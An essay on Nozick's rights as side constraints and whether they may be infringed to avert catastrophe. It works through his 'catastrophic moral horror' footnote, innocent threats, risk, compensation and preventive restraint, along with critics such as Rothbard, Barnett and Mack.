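# Infringing Individual Rights to Avert Catastrophe: Side Constraints and the Catastrophe Exception

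## Rights as side constraints, and the question Nozick left open

A moral right is a claim that a person holds against other people, such as a claim not to be killed, cut open or locked up. Many philosophers think that such rights limit what anyone may do even in a good cause. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five sick ones, although five deaths are worse than one. Absolutists hold that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences of not doing them. Others accept a catastrophe exception, under which people may infringe a normally binding right when the alternative is a catastrophe. Governments and their defenders have relied on versions of this exception to justify bombing cities, torturing prisoners and suspending civil liberties.

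Suppose a new virus is going to kill a hundred million people. One woman is immune. Doctors can make a treatment in time, but only from her tissue, and she would be unlikely to survive the operation to remove it. She did nothing to cause the outbreak and she infects nobody. The doctors explain this and ask for her consent, and she refuses. In ordinary times she plainly has a right not to be operated on against her will. May the doctors operate anyway?

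Respecting her refusal means letting a hundred million people die, but if overriding it is permissible, she had her right only as long as not much depended on it.

Discussions of whether rights may be infringed to avert catastrophe usually start from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The book argues that individual rights leave room for only a minimal state, one that protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. In about six pages, it also explains how a right can block the pursuit of a good result, and philosophers who reject Nozick's politics still use this explanation. In a footnote to those pages, Nozick raised the question of catastrophe but declined to answer it.

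### Constraints and goals

Nozick begins his explanation by imagining an "ultraminimal" state, which forbids private force except in immediate self-defence but protects only the people who buy its protection policies. A defender of this state says that protecting rights is government's only proper job, yet would leave everyone who doesn't pay unprotected. This seems inconsistent, because someone who cares so much about rights would presumably want as few violations of them as possible.

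Nozick answers that this follows only if a moral concern has to work as a goal, something to bring about as much of as one can. Utilitarianism, the theory that people ought to produce the greatest total happiness, has this form, and a familiar complaint against it is that it ignores rights. Suppose a crime has enraged a mob, which is about to go through part of town killing and burning, and an official could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. Utilitarianism would recommend punishing him to save the neighbourhood. The obvious fix is to change the goal from the most happiness to the smallest total of rights violations, with the graver ones weighted more heavily. Nozick calls the result a "utilitarianism of rights" and points out that it still requires the official to punish the innocent man, because doing so violates one person's rights and prevents the many violations the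 mob would commit.

So the role a theory gives rights matters, as well as whether it includes them. Nozick proposes treating rights as side constraints, which limit what one may do in pursuing any goal, including the goal of reducing how often people violate those same constraints.

The utilitarian of rights and someone who accepts side constraints follow different procedures for choosing an act. Let V(a) be the weighted total of rights violations, by anybody, that will occur if the agent does act a. The utilitarian of rights picks the available act with the lowest V. Someone who accepts side constraints first rules out every act in which she herself would break a constraint, then chooses the remaining act that best serves her goals, if she has any. (Nozick avoids saying that morality gives anyone a goal.) In the mob case, the official rules out "punish the innocent man" at the first step,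 however many people the mob will kill, because that step depends only on whether the official would break a constraint.

Nozick himself raises the objection that this can seem irrational. If the concern is that nobody break a constraint, why refuse to break it when doing so would prevent many more breaches? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives a simplified example: A can stop W from killing X, Y and Z only by killing B, and on Nozick's view A still may not kill B. According to that article, the apparent paradox comes from assuming that killing is wrong because its results are bad, and that the badness of several killings adds up. Anyone who makes both assumptions will conclude that A should kill B. Nozick makes neither, so he is not being inconsistent, but he still needs another account of why killing B is wrong.

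The virus case differs from the mob case in that a virus violates nobody's rights. A utilitarian of rights who counted only violations would therefore leave the immune woman alone and let the hundred million die. To recommend the operation, the utilitarian would also have to value people's survival. Side constraints forbid the doctors to operate, whatever the source of the disaster.

### The separateness of persons

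Nozick explains why killing B is wrong by starting from Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means, and then using an argument about what makes one person distinct from another. The steps are as follows.

1. A person can sensibly accept a cost for the sake of a larger benefit to herself. People go to the dentist now to avoid worse pain later.
2. Utilitarians reason about society in the same way. Some people should bear costs when other people gain more from it.
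3. But society is not a person. Nobody exists, over and above the individuals, who pays the cost and then enjoys the benefit.
4. So when some people sacrifice one person for the rest, all they have done is to use that person and benefit the others. "Nothing more," Nozick adds.
5. To use her like this is to take too little account of the fact that she is a separate person, with only one life.
6. Therefore nobody may do it, and least of all a state, which claims the allegiance of all its citizens and so has to be neutral between them.

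John Rawls had already made steps 1 to 3 in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and the two philosophers diverge only after step 3. Rawls concluded that the right principles for society are the ones that separate individuals would agree to under fair conditions, while Nozick moved directly to constraints.

Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because a utilitarian need not believe in any social super-person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, she can start from the claim that it is rational to reduce costs, whoever bears them, and treat the trip to the dentist as the special case in which only one person is involved. Nozick can resist this by insisting, as he does, that costs and benefits balance only within a single life. He writes that there is "no moral outweighing of one of our lives by others". But a utilitarian will want an argument for that claim, which the dentist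 example does not provide.

Even if we grant Nozick this claim, it shows that the gains of the hundred million cannot make up for what the immune woman loses, so the doctors cannot defend the operation by calling it best overall. That removes an argument for operating without yet giving one against it. Critics therefore find a gap between "no balancing across persons" and "no one may be sacrificed". The encyclopedia article traces it to an ambiguous sentence of Nozick's, "There is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others." This could mean that the greater good never justifies imposing a loss on someone, or that whoever imposes the loss wrongs the person who suffers it. Nozick needs the second claim but argues mainly for the first. To get from the first to the second, he relies on step 5, the idea that respecting someone as a separate person consists in not sacrificing her, and a reader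 who doubts the conclusion will doubt that too.

Eric Mack's *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* offers a fuller argument for side constraints in two stages, using Samuel Scheffler's terms. The first stage is a prerogative that allows each person to decline to sacrifice herself for the best overall outcome. The second is a restriction that forbids others to suppress her use of that prerogative, even for the overall good. Mack argues that any reason to accept the prerogative is also a reason to accept the restriction. This is appealing in the virus case, where it would be strange to permit the woman to refuse to volunteer and then let the doctors strap her down. But the argument may support a weaker constraint than Nozick wanted. If the treatment needed only a spoonful of her blood, many people would say that she was not entitled to refuse with a hundred million lives at stake. If the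 prerogative has such a limit, a restriction based on it presumably does too.

Taken at full strength, the premise that lives never outweigh one another has implications even where no rights are at issue. A captain with one lifeboat would have no reason to steer towards five drowning swimmers rather than one. A hundred million deaths would be no worse, in the sense that matters, than one. The question of catastrophe could then hardly arise, because nothing would ever be bad enough to count as a reason for an exception. Nozick thought the question did arise, so either he held a weaker form of the premise or he had not connected the premise with the question.

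In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, Arneson (2011) calls Nozick's discussion brilliant and says that everyone owes Nozick a debt for the idea of a side constraint, even if some form of consequentialism (the view that the best outcome settles what one ought to do) turns out to be true. But he also charges Nozick with an "illicit slide" from "some" to "all", in which a claim that holds up to a point becomes one that holds without limit. Most people accept side constraints to some extent. They think that a modest gain to others does not justify killing an innocent person, and perhaps that quite a large gain doesn't either, but it does not follow that no gain could.

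Nozick offers three options to people who reject his libertarian constraint against aggression. They can reject all side constraints, explain side constraints in a way that doesn't lead to his, or accept the separateness of persons and claim that aggression is compatible with it. His list omits the view many readers hold, or at best fits it awkwardly under the third option. On that view, the separateness of persons is a real and weighty ground for constraints, but its weight is finite.

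### What the footnote does

The footnote is attached to the sentence on page 29 in which Nozick contrasts side constraints with a utilitarianism of rights. Most of it discusses whether one could rewrite a side constraint as a goal. One might give "my violating someone's rights" an infinite negative weight, so that no number of violations prevented elsewhere could outweigh it. Nozick calls such devices gimmicky, but they do show the difficulty about catastrophe, because an infinite weight could not be outweighed even by a catastrophe, while any finite weight could be outweighed by something.

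In the last paragraph of a footnote on page 30, Nozick asks whether side constraints are absolute or "may be violated in order to avoid catastrophic moral horror", and, if they may, what the resulting structure would look like. He writes that he hopes "largely to avoid" this question.

Nozick doesn't answer the question. He also gives no example of a catastrophic moral horror and doesn't define the phrase, so it is unclear what would count. A massacre certainly would, but a plague might be a horror without being a moral one. Yet readers often take the footnote as an admission that rights give way. Boaheng and Cooper (2011), in *Robert Nozick, Libertarian?*, write that it "acknowledges a moral permission" to act against people's negative rights (rights that others not do certain things to them) in such circumstances. Boaheng (2007), in *Nozick's Non-Libertarianism*, had gone further and argued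 that Nozick gave up absolute rights by allowing an exception for catastrophic moral horror, though Nozick only asked whether there should be one.

Nozick's silence matters more because he doesn't keep to it. On the next page he writes that individuals are inviolable, and he explains what he means with the example of a tool. Suppose someone lends you a tool on the condition that you not use it in a certain way unless the gain from doing so exceeds a certain amount. The tool isn't completely yours to use as you like, but Nozick says it is still a tool, "even with regard to the overrideable constraint". It stops being a tool in that respect only if nobody may override the constraint.

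Nozick's point about tools can be applied to the immune woman. If the doctors may operate on her to save a hundred million people but not to save fifty, their use of her is subject to a constraint that lapses at a specified gain. By Nozick's own account, she is then still a tool, though one with generous conditions on its use. So the page after the footnote seems to answer the question he leaves open there, and the answer is absolutism. Varden, in *Nozick’s Kantian Roots*, argues that the whole aim of side constraints in Nozick is to express the inviolability of persons. If so, an exception would compromise the inviolability that the constraints are meant to express.

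A defender of the exception can fairly reply that the comparison is too blunt. People may use a hammer for any purpose, so a person whom they may use only when a hundred million lives depend on it is very far from being a hammer. One could say that inviolability comes in degrees and that hers is very high. Nozick doesn't consider this reply. Accepting it would have meant giving up his unqualified statement that individuals are inviolable, which the rest of the book relies on heavily.

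Two later remarks, both from Nozick's discussion of animals, suggest that he had not made up his mind. On page 39 he describes a position on which nobody may sacrifice persons at all, "or only under far more stringent conditions" than those that apply to animals. On page 41 he asks whether one may inflict some slight discomfort on a person to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering, and remarks that one "may feel the side constraint is not absolute" when one could save people from such suffering. Boaheng treats this as near proof that Nozick thought the constraint should relax, since he would not otherwise have raised the matter. That inference is too quick, because the first remark belongs to a position that Nozick examines and calls too minimal, and the second reports only what one may feel. The example on page 41 also concerns a very small imposition and a large benefit, not a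 catastrophe, and a person could well allow a pinprick to prevent agony while refusing to allow a killing, whatever it would prevent.

Nozick's footnote could be read as evasive. Arneson calls it a "wily footnote", according to *Arneson vs. Nozick on Libertarian Rights*, a reply to him on the libertarian blog Natural Rights Libertarian. But Nozick may have been openly marking a difficulty, since he complains in his preface that philosophers hide the weak points of their views and promises to mark the places where he feels the strain.

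Nozick returned to the question once, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). In passages that Boaheng quotes, he denied that any exceptionless principle makes every act with a given wrong-making feature impermissible. He held that another feature of the act, a "right-making feature", can counterbalance the wrong-making one. In an endnote he described the earlier book as treating side constraints as exceptionless, inside a deductive structure, "but with one cautionary footnote" about possible exceptions in extreme situations.

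In the deductive structure, the fact that an act breaks a constraint is enough to make it impermissible. In the later structure, that fact counts against the act, but other facts can counterbalance it. This is an answer of sorts to the question Nozick put off in 1974, about what a morality with overrideable constraints would look like. It may concede more than the question required, because nothing in the idea of counterbalancing limits it to catastrophes. If a hundred million lives can counterbalance the woman's claim, any reason why ten thousand can't, or ten, has to come from the weights, which the quoted passages do not supply. It is also hard to see how this kind of weighing fits with the claim that no life ever outweighs another.

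Boaheng and Cooper use the footnote for a different purpose, to make sense of Nozick's confusing later statements about politics. In *The Examined Life* (1989) he called his old libertarian position "seriously inadequate" and defended taxing people for programmes they object to. But in *Invariances* (2001) he wrote that a society should coercively demand only an "ethics of respect", which consists of negative rights, and he told an interviewer that year that reports that he had abandoned libertarianism were much exaggerated. Boaheng and Cooper explore the possibility that the footnote connects these positions. If the 1974 book already allowed departures from negative rights in dire circumstances, the later departures look less like a change of mind.

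The suggestion is ingenious, but it does not fit the reasons Nozick gave in 1989. He defended the programmes for their symbolic value as a joint and official expression of concern for other people, not as a way to avert a horror. The footnote covers them only if "catastrophic moral horror" is read very broadly. Boaheng reads it that way in the thesis, where the horror that justifies a tax on bequests is ghastly poverty alongside immense wealth. If that counts as a catastrophic moral horror, the exception is always available.

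### How absolute is absolute?

Nozick asks whether constraints "may be violated", and the word "violated" causes some of the confusion. If violating a right means doing something wrong, the answer is trivially no. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson therefore distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. To *infringe* a right is to act against it, whether or not the act is permissible. To *violate* a right is to infringe it impermissibly. Everyone can agree that the doctors would infringe the woman's right by operating, and the dispute is over whether they would also violate it.

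Someone who thinks the doctors may operate can explain this in two ways. The woman may have a right that the doctors permissibly infringe, or her right may never have covered emergencies like this one, in which case there is nothing to infringe. Both explanations permit the operation, but they differ on what the doctors owe afterwards. If the doctors infringed her right, they took something that was hers, and they owe her or her family an apology and whatever compensation is possible. If her right didn't cover the emergency, they owe no more than they would to anyone who had bad luck.

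The libertarian Randy Barnett rejected the idea that a right can survive a permissible infringement. Criticising Nozick in 1977, he wrote that all violations of rights should be prohibited because "that's what right means". On Barnett's usage, saying that someone has a right settles whether it is permissible to act against it, whereas Thomson treats a right as one consideration, though usually a decisive one. Nozick doesn't consistently follow either usage. Peter Vallentyne, in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, remarks that Nozick writes "frequently (and confusedly)" of justifiability, permissibility and legitimacy when his main subject is justice. If Vallentyne is right, much of the book concerns whether acts are unjust to someone, which leaves open whether such an act could still be permissible when enough is at stake.

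In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, Warren (2026) distinguishes three views of rights by how many exceptions they allow. He borrows Nozick's neutral term "boundary crossing" for an act that enters the area a person's rights protect.

If rights are *absolute*, only the clearheaded and informed consent of the person makes it permissible to cross the boundary.

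If side constraints are *bounded absolute*, they are absolute only under certain conditions, and Warren lists three. The first is that consent was possible. A doctor on an aeroplane may treat an unconscious passenger, who cannot consent but would surely have agreed. The second is that no moral catastrophe is imminent. Warren's example of such a catastrophe is Professor Evil, who designs a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. The third is that the crossing does not serve to avoid a different crossing, as it does when someone running from an axe murderer cuts across the edge of a neighbour's land.

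If they are *restricted*, there are further exceptions, inside the ordinary range of cases where the second group would allow none.

Warren does not endorse the middle position. He spells out its exceptions to keep irrelevant edge cases out of his discussion. He doubts the third exception and has some doubts about the first, and he reports that natural-rights theorists disagree about the second. He says Nozick "punts" on catastrophe, but still places him in the last group because of Nozick's views on risk and compensation, which are unrelated to disasters.

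The idea of a "bounded absolute" may be a contradiction in terms. Boaheng considers it in the thesis and rejects it. He imagines a billionaire hoarding food in a farming community that is dying of famine. A defender of Nozick says that taking the food violates no absolute right, because the billionaire's absolute right never covered famines. Boaheng replies that anyone can be an absolutist on those terms. Ronald Dworkin, an egalitarian who called rights "trumps", also held that rights prevail in ordinary cases but may yield to prevent extraordinary harm to society. If a right can be absolute except when a great deal is at stake, calling it "absolute" no longer distinguishes Nozick's view from those of his opponents.

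This seems correct as a point about the word, and absolutism in the strict sense has no exception for catastrophe. But the label doesn't settle how much a libertarian gives up by admitting the exception. Boaheng thinks the libertarian gives up nearly everything. He argues that if side constraints relax for catastrophes, they relax for all those in dire need through no fault of their own, and the case against redistributive taxation is gone. The Natural Rights Libertarian reply holds that the libertarian gives up "virtually nothing". The reply argues that no rational person would let everyone else on Earth die rather than torture one innocent person to death, so the constraint is not exceptionless. On this view, what remains is a very powerful presumption in favour of rights, still strong enough to exclude almost all of the redistribution that egalitarians want.

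These two mean the same exception but have disasters of very different sizes in mind. An exception reserved for threats to seven billion lives would never justify taxation, while one that covered ordinary destitution would justify little else. Warren objects that, in Nozick's treatment of risk, small differences in where one sets the thresholds make vast differences to what is allowed, and the same objection applies here. The blogger's example shows at most that the constraint yields at some point, not that libertarians can admit the exception without creating problems for their view. They would need to say where that point is and why it is there, without treating the person whose rights are infringed like Nozick's example of a tool lent on conditions.

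Professor Evil is a poor test of the catastrophe exception. He has built a machine that will destroy everything, and the people who rush to stop him are defending themselves. It is far from obvious that he keeps a right not to be stopped, and if he does not, they need no exception to act. The immune woman, by contrast, threatens nobody. Examples of catastrophe often fail to distinguish these two kinds of person, and many apparent cases of overriding a right to save the world involve someone who had no such right.

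## When coercion infringes no right: defence, risk and compensation

Professor Evil and the immune woman differ in their liability. A person is liable to a defensive harm or restraint when she has lost her right against it through her own conduct. A mugger with a knife is liable to a blow that knocks him down, but he keeps his other rights, so nobody may take his house. Professor Evil is plausibly liable to whatever force will keep him from pressing the button.

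One test of whether coercion needs a catastrophe exception is whether it would still be permissible if the same danger threatened one stranger instead of the whole world. People may shoot a man to stop him murdering one person, so shooting Professor Evil needs no such exception. But hardly anyone thinks doctors may kill the immune woman to save one patient, so if they may kill her at all, it is because of the number of lives at stake.

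### Five kinds of person

Nozick holds that his constraint against aggression allows people to use force against someone who threatens them, even if that person is innocent. He discusses this in barely two pages and admits that he is tiptoeing around "incredibly difficult issues". Still, his examples supply most of the distinctions needed for an account of emergencies.

- A *culpable aggressor* attacks someone knowingly and without justification, like a burglar who points a gun at a householder.
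- A *reckless risk-imposer* knowingly exposes other people to serious danger without a good enough reason. Nozick's example is someone who plays Russian roulette on another person.
- An *innocent threat* endangers someone through no choice of his own. Somebody picks up a man and throws him down a well, at the bottom of which you are standing. He will crush you, though your body will break his fall and save him. You have a ray gun that could disintegrate him first.
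- An *innocent shield* threatens nobody but is in the way of the only available defence, like a prisoner whom the enemy has strapped to the front of a tank.
- A *bystander* is not liable and poses no threat. The immune woman is one.

The burglar and the roulette player are liable because of what they have chosen to do. The falling man's case is harder because he has done nothing and so can't have lost a right through his own conduct. Nozick says only that innocent threats fall under "different principles", which he doesn't supply. If you may fire the ray gun, one explanation is that the man's right to life never included a right to go on living by landing on you. Another is that you justifiably infringe his right. Nozick also leaves open whether shooting at the falling man, if permissible, would make you an innocent threat to him, so that he may shoot back.

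The prisoner on the tank has as strong a claim as any bystander. She has done nothing and threatens no one, so a gunner who fires infringes a right she still holds. She differs from the immune woman in how the harm would come about, because the gunner would be glad if she escaped, whereas the doctors need the woman's body. Nozick uses an example to show who falls outside the category of innocent shields. If someone tortures an aggressor's innocent child to make the aggressor stop, the child is not a shield, because the child was never in the way.

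In his chapter on risk, Nozick also gives a rough formula for how much force a defender may use. Let H be the harm that the attacker would do and r his degree of responsibility for it, from 0 to 1. The upper limit on defensive harm is then

f(H) + r × H,

where f(H) is at least as large as H and grows with it. The first term applies to anyone who is going to do the harm, responsible or not. The second lets the defender draw in advance on the punishment that the attacker deserves, and whatever she uses of it comes off his later sentence. Suppose that H is 10 on some scale and f(10) is 12. A defender may then inflict up to 22 on a fully responsible attacker, but only 12 on a psychotic one who is not responsible at all. She may never use more than she needs, and if she would need more than the limit, she has to retreat.

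Because f(H) grows with H, the formula permits very great force against a person who is about to cause a catastrophe, even a blameless one. If the man falling down the well were going to land on a switch and kill a hundred million people, disintegrating him would be well within the limit. But H is the harm that the target of the force would do. The immune woman would do none, so the formula does not permit harming her, however many lives that would save.

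### Why Nozick does not forbid every boundary crossing

Most dangers come from sources other than attackers, and Nozick devotes his fourth chapter to these. He pictures a line around each person in "moral space" that marks the area her rights protect, and asks why others should not be allowed to cross it whenever they pay full compensation. He defines full compensation as whatever leaves the person no worse off than if the crossing had never happened.

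One reason concerns who gets the benefit. Suppose you would pay up to $500 to use my field for a day, and I would accept anything over $100. Any price in between would leave us both better off. If the law lets you take the field and pay me $100 afterwards, you keep the entire gain. Nozick thinks this is unfair, and sees no way to find the right price except to let us negotiate.

His more original reason is fear. A man who hears that his neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think the neighbour lucky. But if somebody told him "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll give you $2,000", he would spend the month afraid. The arm-breaker could compensate his victim for both the injury and the fear. But if assault were allowed whenever the victim was compensated, many other people would be afraid too, and nobody would compensate those who were never harmed. So the public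 has an interest in forbidding assault outright. Few people would fear having their car borrowed if they were fully compensated, so this argument gives no reason to forbid that.

This is an odd argument for a defender of side constraints, because it depends on the consequences of having a permissive rule. Nozick asks whether it is "too utilitarian" and replies that one has to consider the effects of not prohibiting an act as well as the effects of the act. He also limits the argument to acts that cross somebody's boundary, so making people unhappy or afraid is not enough to justify a ban.

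Nozick also rejects the opposite extreme of forbidding every crossing to which the person has not consented, partly because people would then live in constant worry about being punished for accidents. Asking for consent is sometimes impossible too, because nobody knows who will suffer from an activity or because the person is somewhere in a jungle and can't be reached. If an act is valuable, causes no general fear and produces enough benefit to cover compensation, it may be better to allow it and compensate the victims afterwards. Nozick never finds an exact rule for when this is so, but he says in passing that the obstacle to getting consent must be something other than the victim's refusal. The doctors in the virus case therefore can't appeal to this permission, because the woman refused. They also couldn't compensate her for an operation that killed her.

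### Small probabilities of harm

A man who breaks your arm has crossed your boundary, but it is much less clear whether a man whose work has one chance in a million of breaking it has done so. Nozick asks how likely a rights violation must be before imposing the risk of it is itself a violation, and he concludes that the natural-rights tradition has no principled answer.

The obvious proposal, a fixed cut-off for expected harm, would either prohibit much of ordinary life or fail to count petty theft as a violation. It multiplies the probability p of a harm by its size H and counts the act as a violation whenever p × H reaches some fixed value T. The tradition holds that stealing a penny violates its owner's rights, and a thief imposes that loss for certain, so T can be no more than a penny. If death counts as a loss of ten million dollars, or a billion pennies, then anyone who exposes you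 to a one-in-a-billion chance of death violates your rights, and a good deal of ordinary life becomes impermissible. If we raise T far enough to let people run railways and factories near one another, stealing a penny is no longer a violation.

In a footnote Nozick suggests that the search for a cut-off may itself be the mistake, since any point between 0 and 1 will look arbitrary. A better theory might sort risky acts on other grounds, but he says that nobody had produced a satisfactory one. (Philosophers have since built several theories of constraints under uncertainty.)

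Risks also add up. A thousand mines or railways may together worry everyone, even if no single one would worry anybody. Banning them all would be needlessly strict, so somebody has to choose which ones go ahead. Nozick concedes that no one has the authority to make that choice in a state of nature, where there is no government.

Nozick therefore lists three ways of treating a risky activity. People could forbid it, allow it if those who run it compensate the people they actually harm, or allow it if they compensate everyone they expose to the danger. The second option costs much less to administer, but victims who die can't collect. Nozick's solution is that people could sell, while alive, the right to any compensation that would fall due on their deaths. This works for railway accidents, but not for a danger that might kill everybody, because no company would buy a claim it could collect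 only after it had been destroyed and those who owed the money were dead. For such a danger, the remaining options are to ban the activity or to compensate everyone beforehand.

### The driver with epilepsy

Nozick's main example is a man whose epilepsy makes him more likely than others to crash. Nobody can tell in advance whether he will ever hurt anyone, so forbidding him to drive may prevent no harm. But letting him drive exposes others to a risk of injuries he may not have the money to compensate. In a society that depends on cars, a ban also costs him a lot, since he will have to take taxis or hire a chauffeur.

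According to Nozick's *principle of compensation*, people who forbid a merely risky act to make themselves safer must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. For example, the public may keep a risky driver off the road, but only if it compensates him for the disadvantage. The principle also limits which bans people will impose. If the extra safety is worth less to the public than the compensation it would owe the driver, it won't be willing to pay, and he will go on driving.

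Nozick doesn't think that everyone who is forbidden to do something risky should be compensated. Someone who forcibly stops a person from playing Russian roulette on him owes the player nothing, and neighbours who refuse to allow a dangerous process at a factory don't owe its owner the lost profits. Nozick first considers limiting compensation to activities that nearly everyone engages in, such as driving. But whether an activity counts as common depends on how it is described. Few people play Russian roulette, but it is also a dangerous way of having fun, and everyone has fun. He settles instead on compensating people whom a ban disadvantages compared with the normal situation. The factory owner isn't disadvantaged, because he has other ways of making money. If the dangerous process were the only way he could earn a living, Nozick thinks he should perhaps get some compensation.

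Handfield's *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance* distinguishes three cases to determine how much compensation a person can claim when others stop his activity. If the activity benefits others, they owe him the price that free bargaining would have reached. If it only endangers others but he has his own reasons for it, as a driver does, they owe him just enough to remove the disadvantage. If he threatens to play Russian roulette on people purely so that they will pay him to stop, they owe him nothing. Handfield also notes that disadvantage can't depend on how a person feels about his loss. Someone who loved hunting down wrongdoers would be worse off if a state took over the job, yet Nozick does not count her as disadvantaged. Nozick admits that he has no theory of disadvantage, though much of his case for the state depends on one.

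Nozick considers the objection that others either have a right to stop the driver, and so owe him nothing, or have no such right and should leave him alone. He replies that this is "too short", because a right to forbid something can be conditional on compensating the person forbidden. He also warns against treating the compensation merely as the price of crossing a boundary around the driver's risky activity. If it were, the driver could demand enough to be as well off as he would have been without the ban, but the principle gives him less. It makes better sense to say that he never had an unconditional right to expose others to this danger, so a ban with compensation infringes no right of his. Compensation is then a condition of the ban's being permissible, unlike moral residue, which is what one still owes a person after permissibly infringing his right.

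Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Judith Jarvis Thomson, argues that Nozick goes wrong earlier, by treating each risky act as an isolated event in which one person endangers another. In ordinary life everyone both endangers others and is endangered by them, as drivers are. Rabinowitz would treat risk as a problem for the whole population of an area, solve it with public rules about who may do what, and choose the rule-makers by something like democratic procedures. This seems right about the railways and mines, where Nozick himself sees the need for a decision that no individual is entitled to make. But it is a problem for believers in side constraints, because Rabinowitz judges the rules by how close they come to a desired result. They could reply that the result only helps to fix where people's boundaries lie, and that the boundaries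 then constrain everyone as before.

### When the harm depends on a further decision

In chapter 6 Nozick asks how early people may act against a danger. By the usual doctrine, a country may strike first if its enemy is about to attack, but may not start a war merely because a neighbour is growing stronger and might attack one day. Nozick shows that a difference in probability can't fully explain this distinction. Suppose experts estimate a 0.2 or even a 0.5 probability that country Y will use its growing strength to attack country X within ten years. Now suppose instead that Y has started the countdown on a new device that has exactly the same probability of conquering X next week, and otherwise will do nothing. X may attack to stop the countdown but not to stop Y's arming, even though the probabilities are the same.

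The cases differ because once the countdown has begun, the harm can occur without any new decision by Y, whereas if Y is only arming, it will occur only if Y later decides to commit a wrong. On the version of Nozick's underlying principle that allows the most intervention, people may forbid wrong decisions, the acts that carry them out, and dangerous acts that can cause harm without a further wrong decision. They may not forbid an otherwise innocent act on the grounds that it makes the agent's own later wrongdoing more likely, unless the agent planned the act as a prelude to the wrong.

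X may be too weak to resist by the time Y decides. Nozick recognises this problem, but answers that if Y has good reasons for arming and has not committed itself to anything wrong, it is "not absurd" to say that others must leave it alone, even though they will be in a weaker position later. This is plausible for ordinary quarrels, but it is a lot to ask of X when the later wrong would destroy X completely. A government that strikes before Y decides cannot call its act self-defence in Nozick's sense, since those it attacks have so far done nothing to make themselves liable, so it would need the catastrophe exception to justify the attack.

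Nozick extends the point to preventive restraint, meaning any restriction on people to lower the risk that they will violate others' rights. His examples are curfews, weekly reports to an official, gun control, and detention of people who have committed no crime but seem likely to. Restraining someone is impermissible if the evil he may do depends on decisions he has not yet made. If he is more like a mechanism already in motion, others may possibly restrain him, provided they compensate him. Nozick describes the prison this would require as a fenced and guarded resort with hotels and recreation, good enough that other people would try to get in. A society too poor for resorts may still restrain dangerous people, but it must keep compensating them until they are no more disadvantaged than everyone else. He concludes that these conditions leave "little, if any, scope" for legitimate preventive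 restraint.

Nozick's principles leave room for some emergency measures. A man carrying a virus that will kill a hundred million people endangers others just by breathing near them, even if he never chooses to harm anyone. He is an innocent threat, and the authorities could confine him if they compensated him for it. Someone who merely knows how to make such a virus is different, because nothing will happen unless someone chooses to make it. Whether AI developers impose a risk, or only make something that others might later misuse, depends partly on the same distinction.

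### Rothbard, Barnett and Mack

Nozick developed this account to answer anarchists. He imagines a private protection agency that becomes dominant in its territory, forbids outsiders to punish its clients by unreliable methods, and compensates those outsiders by protecting them. If the ban violates nobody's rights, a minimal state can arise without wrongdoing. Several anarchists replied in the first issue of the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, and their objections apply to any theory that permits force against mere risk.

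The economist Murray Rothbard (1977), in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, thought that Nozick's theory set no limit on the use of force against risk. Once people may use force against others because they fear their "risky" activities, he wrote, "any tyranny becomes justified". Warren defends a narrower version of this objection. He says that pointing a gun at a householder is the start of an aggressive act, whereas known robbers who meet for pizza merely raise the chance of one. He would allow force against the gunman as ordinary self-defence, but not against the robbers for meeting.

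But Nozick would also leave the robbers alone. Unless they are using the dinner to plan a robbery, the harm depends on a decision they have not yet made, and the principle in chapter 6 protects them. Rothbard's complaint ignores two limits in Nozick's theory, which rules out force against possible future choices and requires compensation for most other preventive force. Rothbard's side would also find it hard to do without a principle about risk. Warren admits that his idea of an aggressive action does not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments, and it is hard to accept a theory on which nobody may stop a drunk driver until he hits someone.

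Warren's more damaging point is that Nozick's agency may forbid a procedure merely because it doesn't know whether the procedure is reliable. Officials always lack some information, so this permission has no obvious limit. It is also the permission a government would most want in an emergency, when often nobody knows how large the danger is. A defender of Nozick would do better to drop it and require evidence that an activity is dangerous before anyone may forbid it.

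Barnett (1977), in *Whither anarchy?*, argued that Nozick confuses compensation with an agreed price. If I agree to a price, my agreement makes the exchange permissible. Compensation is what a wrongdoer pays afterwards to restore, as far as possible, what he took. Barnett therefore held that "compensation does not make an aggression permissible or justified".

This is true of burglars, but Nozick doesn't say otherwise. Eric Mack complained to Warren that Barnett begs the question, because Nozick claims that stopping someone's risky act and compensating them is not aggression. Unlike the householder, the driver with epilepsy is asking others to bear a danger for his convenience. If neither an absolute right to drive nor an absolute right to be free of all risk is believable, some conditional arrangement between them seems reasonable, and payment is a natural condition. Robert Paul Wolff, a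 left-wing anarchist whom Warren quotes, thought that if Nozick had held consistently to his strong theory of rights, nobody could have acted at all for fear of encroaching on someone else. He also criticised Nozick's compromise, because he thought it left Nozick with only his intuitions for deciding where to stop.

Barnett's objection is stronger when the driver refuses the compensation. Warren points out that on Nozick's view a fair offer is enough to make the ban permissible, even if the driver considers it unfair and refuses it. Someone else must then decide what is fair, usually the people who want him off the road.

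Mack himself objects, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, that Nozick's account of rights has weakened by chapter 4. He draws on a distinction from legal theory. Under a *property rule*, others need my consent before they take or use what is mine. A *liability rule* lets them go ahead without my consent if they compensate me. (This sense of liability is unrelated to the liability of an attacker.) Nozick began with persons whom nobody may use without their consent, but in chapter 4, Mack argues, a right seems to guarantee only that others will not leave its holder worse off on balance. If so, a state could tax people without their consent, provided that the protection it gave them was worth the money, and Nozick would not have needed his long account of protection agencies. When he attacks redistribution in chapter 7, he again treats rights as protecting people's choices.

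Mack himself sets out the best reply. Even if rights start as claims to compensation, other facts usually protect people against killing, maiming and most other serious harms almost as firmly as a property rule, or right to refuse, would. Nobody can compensate a person for killing her. Assault spreads fear that no one will pay for, and where it is possible to ask first, asking is the only reliable way to find the proper price.

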